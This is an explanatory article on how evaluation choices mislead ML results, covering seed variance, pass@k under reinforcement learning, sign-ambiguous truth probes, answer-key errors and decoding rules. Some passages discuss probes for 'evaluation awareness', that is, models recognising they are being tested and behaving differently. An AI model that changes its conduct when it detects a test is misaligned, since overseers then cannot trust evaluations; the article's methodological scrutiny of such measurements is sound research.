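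An average success rate near 0% or 100% limits how much individual runs can differ, as some of Cowling's results show. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, had four seeds for each amount of training data and ten attempts per seed. With 12 demonstrations, it succeeded once in 40 attempts, so no seed can have succeeded more than once. With 100 demonstrations, it succeeded 37 times in 40, so even the worst seed must have scored at least 7 out of 10.

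Large differences between robot runs can also come from something other than the seed. Cowling fine-tuned a pretrained robot model, π0.5, with two recipes. One adjusted less than 0.1% of the model's weights and succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. The other adjusted a much larger part of the model and succeeded in 130 of 200. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 43%, which describes neither recipe. An evaluator who finds two clusters of runs should check whether they all followed the same recipe before attributing the split to chance.

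Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between training methods, even if the runs don't form groups. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a conversation. They compared a reward for correct decisions only with one that added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning.

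Mendi and Bent scored the models with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on speaking and on staying silent and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0.536, training for correct decisions gave 0.520, and adding the bonus gave 0.549. When they repeated one kind of training with different seeds, the scores varied enough to account for these differences. They therefore treat the three models as indistinguishable, and warn that comparing a single run of each method can make variation between seeds look like an effect of the reward.

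## Does training split problems into always solved and never solved?

Training can also divide the problems a single model faces. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reliable on problems it used to solve some of the time, while the model stops solving some problems it used to solve only rarely. The split is seldom complete. Researchers disagree about whether this training also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

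Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the code the model wrote. The reward depends only on whether the answer passes, so RLVR directly pushes up pass@1. Researchers call the model before RLVR the base model.

### What repeated attempts measure

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

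$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this number over its problems. When $k$ is large, pass@k is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of two problems, and training raises one to 100% and lowers the other to 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Before (50% and 50%) | After (100% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
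| 2 | 75% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Training adds 5 points for someone who takes a single answer from the model, but subtracts 17 for someone who can check ten answers and keep a correct one. With 100 attempts the difference disappears, because a problem with a 10% success rate is almost certain to be solved at least once. A fall at very large $k$ therefore requires success rates much lower than 10%. A problem with a 1% success rate still has a pass@256 of 92%, but at 0.1% this drops to 23%.

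The loss arises because pass@k rises steeply with $p$ when $p$ is small and hardly at all when $p$ is large. Its slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which for ten attempts is 10 at a success rate of zero and about 0.02 at 50%. A small improvement therefore raises pass@10 about 500 times as much on a problem the model never solves as on one it solves half the time. If training lowers the success rate on a hard problem and raises it by the same amount on an easier one, average pass@1 stays the same and average pass@k falls for every larger $k$.

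With two attempts, the loss is exactly the variance between problems. If the average success rate is $m$,

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-(1-m)^2 - \text{variance between problems}$$

After training, the example gives 79.75% − 20.25% = 59.5%. When the variance reaches its upper limit, the model solves every problem either always or never. Extra attempts then solve no additional problems, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every $k$, and a graph of pass@k against $k$ is flat.

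### Which problems get worse?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started the debate by comparing base models with RLVR models across several training algorithms, model families and types of task. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models often did better with many. Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve.

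Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this result as polarisation, in which training pushed the success rate towards certainty on some problems and lowered it on others. They inferred this from the shape of the curves, without measuring success rates on individual problems in those models. A real fall in pass@k does show that the model got worse at some problems, because pass@k could not have fallen for any $k$ if every problem's success rate had risen or stayed the same. But the curve doesn't show which problems got worse, or how many.

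In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, and sampled 256 answers to each of 500 test problems before and after training. The average accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, rose from 62.6% to 74.8%. Before training, it solved 78 of the problems on between 65 and 128 of its 256 attempts. After training, it solved 83% of these on more than 128 attempts, and only one fell below 65. Most of these middle problems therefore improved, instead of splitting as they do in the two-problem example.

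The rarely solved problems did less well. Of those that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 61% stayed in that range after training and 17% dropped to zero. Kim and colleagues take such drops as a sign that training sacrifices the hardest problems, but chance in sampling could explain this one. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 256 and training leaves it unchanged, there is a 37% chance that a second set of 256 answers will contain no correct one. That chance falls to 2% for a rate of 4 in 256, and it averages about 14% across the four rates from 1 to 4 in 256. The 17% is therefore better evidence that training failed to raise the success rates on these problems than that it lowered them.

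Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses fall on problems that the base model occasionally solves but usually gets wrong. Zhou calls these boundary problems and defines them by two thresholds, which correspond to a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%.

These problems are vulnerable because, under the common algorithm GRPO, a problem contributes almost nothing to the update if all its sampled answers are wrong. With eight answers per problem, all eight are wrong 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and 66% of the time when it is 5%. Updates from easier problems also change the weights that all problems share, and may make a correct answer even less likely before the training program samples and rewards one.

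Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, using three seeds. The table gives the average results on test problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The fall at 256 attempts is only 0.8 points, about one standard deviation between seeds, although all three runs finished below the base model. On MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose slightly. The trained model is also far from splitting problems into always solved and never solved, since the share it solves still climbs from 25% with one attempt to 68% with 256. On the problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, it succeeded on about 37% of attempts on average.

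The small overall fall hides a large one among the boundary problems, where pass@256 dropped by 39 points in a diagnostic set of 3,000 problems. The number of problems behind this figure is unclear, because one of Zhou's tables lists 654 lost boundary problems while another lists 201 lost problems of all types. The loss was largely avoidable. Zhou ran a second version of the training that kept the model close to the base model on any problem the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 on the boundary problems then hardly changed, and on the Omni-MATH test it rose to 73.0%, with pass@1 at 29.0%.

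*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to a complete split, from tests of ProRL on logic puzzles. ProRL is a model with 1.5 billion parameters and unusually long reinforcement learning. On puzzles about family relationships, it solved 84% with one attempt and 86% with 2 to 512 attempts, so it solved most of the puzzles almost every time and the rest almost never. The base model rose from 14% with one attempt to 96% with 512. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL rose only from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model rose from 4% to 40%.

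Wu and colleagues chose these puzzles to illustrate lost coverage, so they aren't typical. On nine other sets of puzzles, both models reached 100% with enough attempts, but ProRL needed far fewer. On a hard graph-colouring task, for instance, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model.

### Polarisation without reinforcement learning

This kind of split can also occur without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) reports one in robot policies that learned only by imitating demonstrations. The split is between starting positions rather than questions, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts from the same position succeeds.

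For a simulated threading task, they trained a policy on 200 demonstrations and tested its checkpoints on the same 500 starting positions, with 32 attempts at each. Early in training, the policy improved across the starting positions. Later, the share of positions with no successes began to grow again, and so did the share with many successes. On this and other tasks, pass@k for large $k$ peaked early and then declined, while pass@1 levelled off or kept improving.

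Sun and colleagues connect the decline to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their predictions in situations that neither had seen. The predictions grew more alike at first and then diverged, as if each policy had started to memorise its own demonstrations. When the researchers added synthetic demonstrations, pass@10 no longer fell late in training, and pass@1 stayed the same or rose.

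Supervised training doesn't always lose coverage in this way. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same mathematics dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with a form of RLVR. With 256 attempts per problem, the supervised version solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the RLVR version solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the RLVR version solved 40.8% with one attempt and the supervised version solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR version solved 55.1%, the supervised version 66.9%, and the base model 63.2%.

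The comparison isn't entirely even, because supervised training copies worked solutions, which may contain steps the model would not have found itself. Kim and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems the model could solve only when those answers introduced new knowledge. When the answers introduced only new patterns of reasoning, the model improved on easier problems but worsened on the hardest, much as it did with RLVR.

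### Gains hidden inside a net loss

A fall in pass@256 means that a model lost more problems than it gained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem.

The base model solved 711 of these problems at least once and never solved the other 265. After two epochs, the trained model had solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it could still solve only 38 of those 70, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711. The net loss was 114 problems, or 11.7% of the total. Much of the decline came late in training, when pass@1 barely improved. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%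 to 70.6%.

Some of these gains and losses are bound to be luck, as with the rarely solved problems in Kim and colleagues' study. Yuan and colleagues calculated how often luck would produce each one. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two tests together contain only one correct answer, that answer is equally likely to fall in either test, so an apparent gain is weak evidence of improvement. With five correct answers, the chance that all of them fall in the later test is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

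Luck can't explain why losses outnumber gains, because if training had changed nothing, each problem that switched would have been equally likely to switch either way. Many of the 38 gains could still be accidental. The evidence for gains is stronger over the whole of training, where the model solved about a quarter of the 265 problems at two or more tested checkpoints in a row, which is harder to attribute to a single lucky answer.

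Wu and colleagues made the same count for published models, using between 256 and 8,192 attempts per question.

| RLVR model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

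Losses outnumber gains in every row, but by the same reasoning, the last two differences are small enough to be chance. The larger models could also still solve about 99% of the problems that their base models could solve. Training mainly made these models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and few problems were gained or lost. All the models in the table are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

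Yuan and colleagues argue that standard RLVR is bound to lower pass@256, regardless of what else the model learns. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can change the model's weights in ways that hurt its performance on other problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They conclude that a drop in overall pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

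### Does the training add new ability?

The disagreement depends partly on what it means for a model to be unable to solve a problem. A language model normally gives every possible answer at least a minute probability, so in principle it could produce any correct answer eventually. Evaluators can only report that it failed in a certain number of attempts. Wu and colleagues give the standard limit on what such a failure establishes. After $n$ failures in $n$ attempts, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate is

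$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, all wrong | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A problem that looks impossible after 128 attempts may therefore be solved within 8,192. Sampling settings also matter. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all used settings that favour a model's more likely words and exclude the least likely ones. A correct answer that depends on an excluded word has zero probability under those settings, though the model might find it under others.

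Wang and colleagues, among others, hold that RLVR adds ability, and they explain how it could do so without teaching new facts. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability of solving the problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Modest improvements on each step can therefore lead the model to regularly solve a problem it almost never solved before.

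To test this, they invented four systems of symbolic algebra, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts. On the chains they solved, their average success rate was about 60%. Pass@k also rose at large $k$, unlike in the studies of mathematics benchmarks. Here too, training had a downside, since Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

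Someone who shares Yue and colleagues' view could accept much of this and still deny that the ability was new. A model with a success rate of 0.24% fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but would succeed about 20 times in 8,192 attempts, so the longer test would show that the base model could already solve the problem. But for a user who can check eight answers, training raises the chance of getting a correct one from about 2% to 77%. Both sides could agree on all these numbers and disagree only about whether to call the change a new ability.

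Kim and colleagues compared RLVR with fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers, which should work about as well if RLVR only makes those answers more frequent. This fine-tuning raised test accuracy by just 0.8 points. Fine-tuning the base model on the RLVR model's correct answers raised it by 11.6 points, almost to the RLVR model's own level. The RLVR model's answers were evidently better to learn from, even though RLVR had not extended the range of problems the model could solve. Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR produced answers of a quality that the base model had lacked, at least in models this small.

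Wu and colleagues report that the ProRL team replied to sceptics that the narrowing occurs only in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly extend a model's range elsewhere. The count for ProRL-1.5B-v2 partly supports this. New problems made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics but only 0.7% in mathematics. But even outside mathematics, it gained 39 problems and lost 113. Wu and colleagues, who include four members of the ProRL team, conclude that the gains are real but limited.

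Another reply, from Wen and colleagues (2025), is that pass@k gives credit for a correct final answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. They propose counting an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are right, and report that RLVR looks better on that measure. Their objection matters most when there are many attempts. Every answer on the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yuan and colleagues note that Yue and colleagues found RLVR models falling behind base models on AIME at that number of attempts. Real models don't guess at random, but a base model's answers are more varied than an RLVR model's, so it probably has more chances to be right by luck. The base model may never have known how to solve some of the problems that training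 appears to lose.

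## Which labelling and scoring choices make a result look meaningful when it is not?

A base model can look more capable than it is because pass@k counts only the final answer, however the model reached it. Other labelling and scoring choices can mislead more seriously, by making equally good policies look like opposites or making a correct model look wrong.

### Labels that could be swapped

In a signalling game, a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players earn a reward of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the two codes that always earn the reward. In one, signal 0 means state 0 and signal 1 means state 1, and the other swaps these meanings.

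Freeborn pictures the players learning a code by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. After a success, each player adds another copy of the ball they drew. Suppose the first success comes from signal 0 in state 0. The sender will then choose signal 0 in that state with probability 2/3, and the receiver will respond to signal 0 with act 0 with the same probability. Signal 0 therefore works less well in state 1, where signal 1 tends to take over. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that this rule leads to optimal coordination in the long run. Neither code has an advantage at the start, so each should emerge in about half of all runs.

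Suppose an experimenter decides that signal 1 should mean state 1 and scores the senders against that key. About half of the senders score 100% and the rest score 0%, although every sender-receiver pair earns the full reward. The split comes entirely from the key. It would matter only if players from separate runs had to work together, because a sender would fail every time with a receiver that had learned the opposite code.

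An evaluator can check whether a difference between groups comes only from labelling by swapping the labels for the low-scoring group and seeing whether the difference disappears. Some differences will remain. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) shows that players with more states and signals can settle on an imperfect code, in which some states share a signal while another state uses several. One such code in the paper earns only 80% of the best possible reward, and renaming the signals would not improve it.

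The same ambiguity affects methods that look for a representation of truth inside a language model without using an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A probe, which is a small formula applied to the model's internal activity, then gives each statement a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training adjusts the probe to minimise

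$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the contrast-consistent search loss is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to the true statement and 0.1 to the false one has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that swaps the two values. Training can therefore find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without determining which end is "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labellings and kept the higher accuracy, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) does the same.

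Keeping the higher of accuracy and 1 minus accuracy gives a bonus to a probe that only guesses. On an even number $n$ of yes-or-no questions, its average score is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

If the reported score is the higher of a classifier's accuracy and its accuracy with every answer flipped, random guessing scores an average of 59% on 20 questions, 54% on 100 and 52% on 400. Averaging over many test sets doesn't remove this bonus, because no score can fall below 50%. Most of the test sets that Burns and colleagues used had about 400 questions, so the bonus explains little of CCS's average accuracy of 71.2%.

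The bonus is larger when researchers also pick the best of several probes. If ten independent probes guess on 20 questions, the chance that at least one scores 75% or more under its better labelling is about one in three. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found this kind of inflation in probes for "evaluation awareness", which are supposed to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually score these probes by ignoring the sign and taking the best result from any layer of the model.

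Noël built meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two sides of the example pairs behind one set of published probes. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions scored between 70% and 116% as high as the published probes. To be meaningful, a probe's score therefore has to beat the scores of meaningless directions, which is much harder than beating zero. Some results survive a correction. Another study found a correlation of 0.60 between model size and evaluation awareness, which fell only to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the increase that comes from choosing the best layer.

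A few labelled questions, kept out of the final test, are enough to determine the sign. If a probe separates 70% of questions correctly, a majority of 11 labelled questions will give the right sign 92% of the time. Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to determine it without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group that contains these conjunctions should be the false one.

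The evaluator should then keep the same sign for every test set. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements point partly opposite ways, with a cosine similarity of −0.415 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). If a probe is 90% accurate on affirmative statements and 10% accurate on negated ones, choosing the better labelling separately for each type would give 90% for both and hide that the probe gets most negated statements wrong.

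### Names chosen after the fact

In the signalling game, partners of the second group of senders understand their signals perfectly. If the experimenter called the two groups "honest" and "deceptive", readers would wrongly expect the second group to mislead its partners.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and warned that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands.

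People can make the same mistake with groups of policies, because a low score can have many causes. Bob scored 0% on A questions by refusing to answer them. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the runs that scored near 0% on MMLU had not learned the answer format. Someone who saw only the scores might call either group deceptive.

A name can also be wrong when the measurement behind it scores very well. The test set for evaluation awareness compares multiple-choice questions about testing with real requests from users. Noël showed that a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly from the words in each prompt alone. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to ordinary use. A probe that detected only the multiple-choice format would also score well, so a high score on this test set is weak evidence that models recognise tests, although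 they may still do so.

One label can also cover several different measurements. Noël built 36 directions for evaluation awareness by combining six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. In one family of four models, changing only the description of ordinary use reversed the correlation between model size and evaluation awareness, from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few, but the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others in two other model families, one with six models and one with four.

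Researchers sometimes drop a label after finding that it describes very little. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* began with the idea that truth is a "phase", like the angle of a wave. The supposed phase turned out to be the positive or negative sign of an ordinary direction, and the paper retracts the description.

Barzdukas and colleagues avoided most of these problems with their characters Alice and Bob. The names are neutral, the researchers specified what each character would do before training, and every answer in the basic experiment includes the character's name. An evaluator who discovers groups in existing results can't do all of this, but can still call them group 1 and group 2 and describe what they do. The evaluator should use a stronger name only after testing a prediction that follows from it. For example, if a group is aware of evaluations, its behaviour should change when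 a test is reworded to look like ordinary use.

### Tests with only one right answer

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) seemed to show that GPT-4 had almost completely lost the ability to identify prime numbers in three months. The researchers asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Because these changes were in opposite directions, the two models' average accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 44.6%.

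Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any mathematics. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. The models often listed the possible divisors without trying any of them.

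Let $t$ be the chance that a model answers "prime" when the number is prime, and $f$ the chance that it answers "prime" when the number is composite. A test with only primes measures $t$. On equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy is

$$\frac{t + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

A model that ignores the number has $t = f$, so it scores 50% whichever answer it prefers.

Chen and colleagues added composite numbers in a revised version of their paper that August, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The drop was much smaller than the original 95 points, but it suggests that the March version could tell some composites from primes. Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded that all four versions were equally bad. Their conclusion may differ partly because they had excluded composites with a factor below 30, such as even numbers, which are the easiest to recognise.

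Even a balanced test can hide a change in behaviour if the evaluator reports only the average. If GPT-4 had switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", its average accuracy would have stayed at 50%, but the switch would have mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old behaviour. The evaluator needs to include both kinds of question and report the accuracy on each. The same applies when testing the Tülu 3 models on true and false claims about inventions.

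### Groups sorted by their scores

Researchers can make identical policies look like two different groups by sorting them by score. Suppose many policies guess the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and a researcher divides them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The halves average about 59% and 41%. On 20 new questions, both average 50%.

The table compares this with two populations that really differ. In each case, the researcher uses the first test to form the halves and keeps the same halves for the second test.

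| True accuracy of the policies | Halves on the first test | Same halves on a new test |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 59% and 41% | 50% and 50% |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 62% and 38% | 56% and 44% |
| Half 98%, half 8% | 98% and 8% | 98% and 8% |

The first two populations look almost the same on the first test. On the new test, the gap disappears for the guessing policies and shrinks by about half for the policies at 60% and 40%, because luck on the first test had put some of the 40% policies in the higher half and some of the 60% policies in the lower half.

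The same thing happens when researchers sort questions, or keep the training run with the best score. They can avoid it by choosing the groups with one set of results and measuring them with another. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one set of runs to pick out physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and another set to calculate the model's accuracy on them.

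A new test can't expose every false group. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer will be marked wrong every time. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines such errors in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to one relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, excluding a few that the relabelling left undecided. When Guo gave the classifiers eight new crops of each of these images, their answers matched the original label only 0.7% of the time.

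### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

A common way to build a harder benchmark is to keep only the questions that models fail. Guo's figures imply that the strictest filter would keep about 21% of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images left were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could recognise, which is what such a filter is meant to find.

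A wrong answer key can also make questions seem to fall into opposed groups during training. On a yes-or-no question with the wrong key, a model's measured accuracy is 100% minus its true accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, and training raises the model's true accuracy from 60% to 95% on all of them. Measured accuracy then rises from 60% to 95% on the correctly keyed questions and falls from 40% to 5% on the others, while the average rises from 58% to 86%. An evaluator who sorted the questions by how their measured accuracy changed would see a large group improving and a small one getting worse, although the model had improved equally on both.

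Flawed questions, wrong reference answers and grading mistakes are common in some recent benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The question or reference answer was flawed in 194 cases, the grader made a mistake in 95, and the model was wrong in only 19. In one case, the grader gave the model zero for answering that the tension in a rope was $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although this equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

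Correcting the errors changed some scores greatly. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PRISM-Physics rose from 13.0% to 94.6%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the physicists had removed 26 of the 100 questions and the second test used a different grader. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics, they kept 49 of the 50 questions and the same grader, and the model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The physicists had rewritten or corrected 29 of those questions, and clearer wording may account for some of the gain.

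For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This was efficient for finding correct answers marked wrong, but it would miss wrong answers marked right. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, describes both kinds of error and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected working code because it didn't match a detail missing from the instructions. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

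The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark's public tasks. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Their score could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of programming ability. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

A strict grader can reverse the direction of a change. Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's code would run exactly as written. The share that ran fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When those marks were removed, about 70% of the June programs succeeded, more than in March.

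But a wrong answer key doesn't always change a study's conclusion. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve language models on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 of the key's answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, agreed that 125 were wrong, outdated or otherwise doubtful. Dropping those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied models. Similarly, when Guo corrected the labels in half of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point.

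Questions that nearly every model gets wrong are a sensible place to start an audit, especially if the models agree on another answer. The medical study had 94 questions that all twelve models missed and for which at least eight chose the same alternative. The reviewer rejected the published key for 59 of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, compared the key with the original exam for every question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys. Most of the other questions were difficult or depended on an image or another question.

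Statistical screening can extend the search for faulty questions to those that some models get right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

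Someone still has to decide whether a flagged answer key is wrong, because strong models may share a misconception, and a language model acting as auditor may share it too. An auditor should also check a random sample of questions the models got right, as the medical study did, without knowing which group each question came from.

### Scoring rules that exaggerate small differences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses. At temperature 1 it samples according to those probabilities, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, which researchers call greedy decoding.

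Greedy decoding can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of answering as Alice and a 45% chance of answering as Bob on every question. Bob gives almost half the answers at temperature 1 but none at temperature 0, where an evaluator could easily conclude that the model no longer answers as Bob at all. Even if the probability of Alice averages only 52% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, greedy decoding will produce Alice on about 84% of them.

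Barzdukas and colleagues found this effect in their own results. They measured accuracy at temperature 0 but read the probability of each name directly from the model. Training on A questions doubled the probability of Alice, from about 50% to 100%, so accuracy on those questions should also have doubled, but it rose only from 40% to 63%. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, it rose from 30% to 60%, as expected. This supports the earlier suggestion that greedy decoding exaggerated a slight initial preference for the character who was willing to answer.

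Majority voting also makes a small difference look like a wide split. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of answering one yes-or-no question correctly and a 45% chance on another. If an evaluator takes the majority of 101 sampled answers to each question, the majority will be correct about 84% of the time on the first and 16% on the second. Average accuracy across the two questions is 50% with or without voting.

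Neither rule is wrong in itself. If users will run the model at temperature 0, evaluators should test it that way. But to estimate how evenly the model is divided between two behaviours, they should instead sample at temperature 1 or read the probabilities directly.

Comparing answers in pairs can exaggerate a difference even more. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, to test which solutions the models would assign higher probability. A common measure is pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular incorrect solution.

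Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the other half are divided equally between two kinds of error. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each incorrect one 25%. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model doesn't favour correct solutions over incorrect ones as a whole. Krestnikov therefore also measured the correct solution's share of the total probability,

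$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{incorrect}_i)}$$

which is 50% for such a model, however many kinds of error there are.

In one experiment, Krestnikov changed the number of false rules that generated the incorrect solutions.

| False rules | Pair accuracy | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
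| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

With a second false rule, pair accuracy rose by 32 points while the share barely changed. Krestnikov first used this rise as his main evidence that models prefer correct solutions because correct solutions are easier to compress than unpredictable errors. He withdrew that inference after measuring the share, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism it has demonstrated.

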